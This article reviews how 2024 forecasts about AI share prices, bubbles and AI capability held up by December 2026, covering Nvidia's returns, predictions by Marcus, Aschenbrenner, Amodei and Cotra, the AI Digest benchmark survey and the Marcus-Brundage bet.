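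Investors who bought the whole market or a range of chip companies on either date in 2024 did well, even after the autumn's losses. Nvidia's shareholders gained very little. Someone who bought on 18 June 2024, the day Nvidia first became the world's most valuable company, had gained only about 2%. Nvidia's earnings per share had more than quadrupled since mid-2024, but its price-to-earnings ratio had fallen by three-quarters, which cancelled out nearly all of that growth.

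Nvidia's earnings grew about twice as fast as its 2024 price required, so the price test suggests that the shares were not overpriced that year, despite this disappointing return. The return was poor because investors in December 2026 doubted that those earnings would last. If the earnings do last, the shares were underpriced in 2026.

Cho had expected other companies to share in Nvidia's success, and the chip index's much larger gain suggests he was right. Another Goldman Sachs forecast from 2024 looks too cautious so far. Christian Mueller-Glissmann, a strategist at the bank, found that long-run returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be above average only in the most favourable AI scenario. The index has since risen by nearly 13% a year before dividends, above its long-run average. But two and a half years is too short to judge a long-term forecast.

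### Do bubbles take a long time to burst?

Covello thought in 2024 that AI was a bubble but advised investors to keep their shares in the companies supplying the AI industry, especially chipmakers. He told Nathan and Grimberg that spending would continue despite his doubts, and that one of the main lessons of his career was that "bubbles can take a long time to burst". Investors who followed this advice with a broad mix of chip shares have made a lot of money, even though Covello was wrong about how quickly useful applications would appear.

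The dotcom bubble is good evidence for his lesson. Alan Greenspan, then head of America's central bank, asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. The Nasdaq rose from about 1,300 at the time to 5,049 in March 2000, then fell to 1,114 in October 2002, lower than when he spoke. A sceptic in 1996 would have looked wrong for more than three years. The October 2026 record came only 27 months after Covello's interview.

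However, the claim that "bubbles take a long time to burst" can't be tested on AI shares without a date and a price, because any rise can be explained as a bubble that hasn't burst yet and any fall as the burst. Shares of every kind crash from time to time, so a prediction that AI shares will crash eventually will probably come true.

Covello's view of what causes shares to fall is also hard to test. He said he had never seen a share fall only because it was expensive, and that a deterioration in the business was "almost always the culprit". Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year before its shares nearly halved, which looks like a counterexample, but he could reasonably reply that the company's management and its customers' finances had deteriorated.

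In the same report, Sheridan said he didn't think AI was a bubble. But he said most bubbles have ended because the cost of capital changed dramatically or demand weakened, rather than because companies stopped investing in a technology that was slow to pay off. By December 2026 interest rates had risen and OpenAI was missing its revenue target. These were early signs of both problems, but Nvidia's sales were still growing.

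One fair test of a bubble is whether AI shares fall below their mid-2024 prices and stay there, as technology shares fell below their 1996 level in 2002. The Nasdaq would have to fall another 27% from its early December 2026 level to reach its mid-2024 level, and the chip index another 42%.

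## Which predictions made in 2024 about AI capability held up?

Many 2024 forecasts about AI capability can already be checked, though it may take years to settle whether AI shares were overpriced. Sceptics were mostly right that particular things, such as artificial general intelligence, would not happen by the end of 2025, but wrong that progress was running out. The boldest optimists were right that AI would keep improving but often expected results too soon. People who predicted scores on particular tests came closest.

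The table shows how well some of the best-known forecasts held up. One comes from *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: no GPT-5 (or a disappointing one) and no massive advance | March 2024 | End of 2024 | Mixed |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any one person | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
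| Lovely: the next generation of models will disappoint | June 2024 | No date | Mixed |
| Aschenbrenner: AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job | June 2024 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Acemoglu: few if any transformative changes | June 2024 | 2034 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | October 2024 | No date | Not yet due |
| Sevilla: a lull between large models need not mean a slowdown | November 2024 | No date | Right |
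| Narayanan and colleagues: rapid but uneven gains from reasoning | December 2024 | "Short term" | Right |
| Marcus: no general intelligence, and agents still unreliable | New year 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |

### What the sceptics got right

In March 2024, Marcus posted seven predictions for the year. He expected seven to ten models at GPT-4's level but no massive advance. He also expected price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), modest lasting use by businesses and modest profits. He judged all seven "pretty much right on the money" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, with a possible caveat for o3.

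Most of the predictions were right. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year, prices fell quickly and models kept making things up. But the prediction of no massive advance holds only if nothing except GPT-5 could count as one. Marcus discounted o3 because OpenAI had announced it without releasing it, but that reason doesn't apply to o1, which was far ahead of GPT-4 and already available to customers.

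Marcus then made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 of them with high confidence. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of the 17 came true. But many of the 17 said that a known problem would persist, and hallucinations, reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits and heavy power use were all likely to continue whether AI was stalling or speeding up. If a prediction has a 95% chance of coming true when progress is stalling and a 90% chance when it is accelerating, someone who thought the two equally likely should raise their probability of a stall only from 50% to 51% when the prediction comes true.

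A more informative prediction, which he made with low confidence, was that 2025 might bring no "GPT-5 level" model, meaning one that people in the field generally accepted as a huge leap across the board. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, but few people described it as such a leap. He also suggested that models like o1 would be good where developers could create high-quality training data, but only incrementally better than GPT-4 elsewhere. He was right about where the gains would be largest.

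In June 2024, Lovely predicted that people would be disappointed by the next generation of models, and many did find GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 disappointing. The forecast's premise, quoted in Lovely's later essay, was weaker. It held that there had been only "marginal improvements" since GPT-4, a claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made out of date that same month. Lovely withdrew the forecast after o3. That was the right response to the evidence on capability, but the forecast was about people's reactions, and it held up better than Lovely later believed.

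Acemoglu told Nathan and Grimberg it was "all but certain" that current AI models would not come close to HAL 9000, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, within ten years. The prediction is hard to judge because it is unclear what he meant by current models. A model from 2024 will never improve, but if he meant the general design, reasoning models test the prediction.

Acemoglu also thought AI might revolutionise science over 20 to 30 years, with people still in charge. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, with the help of Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several AI-assisted results from a ten-day period and notes that people still set the agenda. Acemoglu has been right about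 people's role so far, but his timetable looks too slow for mathematics. There is much less evidence that it is too slow for the rest of science.

### What the optimists got wrong

Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Taylor (*2025 in AI predictions*) scored this as mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*) called this the old forecast with a later date, and said he had offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply.

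Some of the wrong predictions were close. Aidan McLau, a social media commentator, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. Taylor correctly marked the forecast false. But someone who thought such a result was decades away would have scored better on that question despite having a much less accurate picture of what was coming.

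Forecasts about open-weight models did well. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2024 that an open model would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests within a year. It graded this prediction correct because DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 on the AIME, a set of MATH problems and SWE-bench Verified. Another forecaster expected an open model that matched o3 and fit in 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. Taylor called this false but close, since DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter.

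Aschenbrenner thought models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They did on exams, though not in most jobs. He also called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. There is still a year left for that to happen, and it no longer looks outlandish given METR's findings about Anthropic. But in January 2026, Cotra thought technical progress would basically halt if a lab fired all its human researchers. She put the chance of nearly full automation by the end of 2026 at 10%.

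Aschenbrenner deserves more credit for his less quoted argument that letting models work on a problem for far longer would produce large gains. He made it three months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, described an AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and work alone for days or weeks. He said it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so no result in 2026 could have proved him wrong. Anthropic was firmer in 2025, saying it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. AI has come closest to that description in mathematics and programming. Extremely good novels look much further off, since Cotra described AI agents' writing as still poor in August 2026.

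In March 2025, Amodei wrongly predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor scored the prediction as false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code is a poor way to measure who is doing the work.

### Products that arrived late

Companies sometimes missed forecasts about their own products, which should be the easiest to get right because the companies control the work. Anthropic's new Opus, promised for 2024, came out in May 2025. OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 and released it that December. Marcus predicted that OpenAI would keep showing products months before most people could use them, and it soon did so with o3.

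Agents fell furthest short of what companies promised for 2025. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said early that year that agents were about to start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* found little sign of one outside programming. In one test, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a menu on a property website.

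Marcus predicted that agents would be overhyped and far from reliable in 2025, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". He was right, but the exception was important because coding agents became a large business that year.

### The forecasts in between

Sevilla told Time in November 2024 that a temporary lull did not necessarily mean a wider slowdown. He was right, but the prediction was easy, since it would have been wrong only if a lull always meant a slowdown. It was still useful, because many people were treating the lack of a successor to GPT-4 as strong evidence of a slowdown.

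Narayanan and colleagues made riskier predictions in December 2024. They forecast rapid short-term gains from reasoning methods, but expected these gains to be uneven and less predictable than before. They also thought models might be able to build complete apps from a single prompt if the early reasoning models' trouble with agents was fixed. Coding agents can now nearly do this.

The 2024 predictions about the speed and unevenness of AI progress were right, but the claim about predictability has held up less well, at least for benchmark scores over the following year.

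### What 421 forecasters expected

The best evidence comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends, which asked people to predict the best AI scores on five tests at the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

Two of the tests are new here. RE-Bench sets open-ended machine-learning problems, with a score of 0 for the code the model starts with and 1 for a strong human solution. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

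| Test | Best score after o3's announcement | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (original set) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The second column also shows what the scores would have been if progress had stopped. Actual scores beat that baseline on all five tests and tripled on OSWorld. The median forecast was closer than the baseline to the actual score on every test, but only slightly on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast missed by 7 points and the baseline by 9. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also overestimated progress on that test. It forecast 85% by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5%.

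The forecasters had some help because OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher on FrontierMath than earlier models, three weeks after the survey opened. Predicting a score of 40% on that test was bold before the announcement and much less so afterwards. The outcome data are also imperfect. For example, the RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems.

The sample was far from typical. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That half predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but their one-year forecasts were about as accurate.

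Even this enthusiastic group underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

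### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has money on the question too. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus and Brundage chose ten tasks in three groups:

- **Ordinary adults could do them.** Follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
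- **They need an expert.** Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **They would test the most able people.** Write Pulitzer-standard books, write Oscar-standard screenplays, make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible for roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

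At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if AI's chance of passing is above 20/22, or 91%. Marcus needs the chance of failure to be only above 9%, so he could take the bet even if he thought AI would probably pass. Passing also requires success on at least eight of the ten tasks, which is a high threshold. If AI had an independent 80% chance of success on each task, its chance of passing would be 68%.

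In September 2026 Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks, which is probably too harsh. At the end of 2025 Taylor thought AI could perhaps already pass one of the reading tasks. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in a form that a computer has checked, which suggests that translating ordinary published proofs into such a form is within reach. To pass that task, though, a system must succeed on all 20 papers in the test.

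AI must make the scientific discovery with little or no human involvement, so the Riemann proof would not count. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months.

The bet is still open, and Marcus is in the stronger position. If AI falls short on the books and the screenplays, it must succeed at all eight other tasks, including the discoveries, for Marcus to lose.

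### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. Her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low for revenue. She made new forecasts in January 2026 and was too cautious about capability.

The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent, faster pace continued. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

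Getting from 12 hours to 100 by then requires a doubling about every three and a half months, close to the pace people were reporting in November. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so Cotra based her revision partly on software projects that agents had completed outside METR's tests.

She had also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five with a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her August update, gives their status:

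| Subject | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at a complex new game: not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent long text game: not done |
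| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal: ambiguous |

Overall, Cotra thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while video and organising were roughly on schedule. She doubted that she should change her forecasts of more extreme outcomes by as much, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

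### Judging a plateau from inside it

One year of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index is too little to distinguish a plateau from ordinary progress if each score is as uncertain as GPT-4's, which has an error of 4.7 points either way in the newer data. If two models have independent errors of that size, their scores must differ by about 6.6 points (4.7 × √2) before the difference is clearly above zero. Conventional models were gaining about 6 points a year, so a normal year's gain would more often than not have been indistinguishable from no progress.

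A long wait for the next large model was no more reliable as a sign of a plateau. Anyone who declared a plateau whenever OpenAI went 18 months without a new numbered GPT model would have declared one in December 2021, 15 months before GPT-4. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Time in November 2024 that a few months might not be long enough to judge. "You could hit a plateau and then hit extremely rapid gains," he said.

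Harder tests make progress measurable again, but not for long. In the summer of 2025 Epoch AI added a fourth, harder tier to FrontierMath, and the best score that July was about 5%. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. A chart of that tier will now look flat however much models improve, just as MMLU did after GPT-4. A flat chart is therefore evidence of a plateau only if the test still has room for higher scores.

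Unreleased models are the hardest problem, because outsiders hear about only some of them. The November 2024 reports were largely right about Orion, but their readers could not have known how well o3 would do six weeks later. Even the day after OpenAI announced o3, Lovely found headlines in the New York Times, Wired, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggesting that AI progress was slowing.
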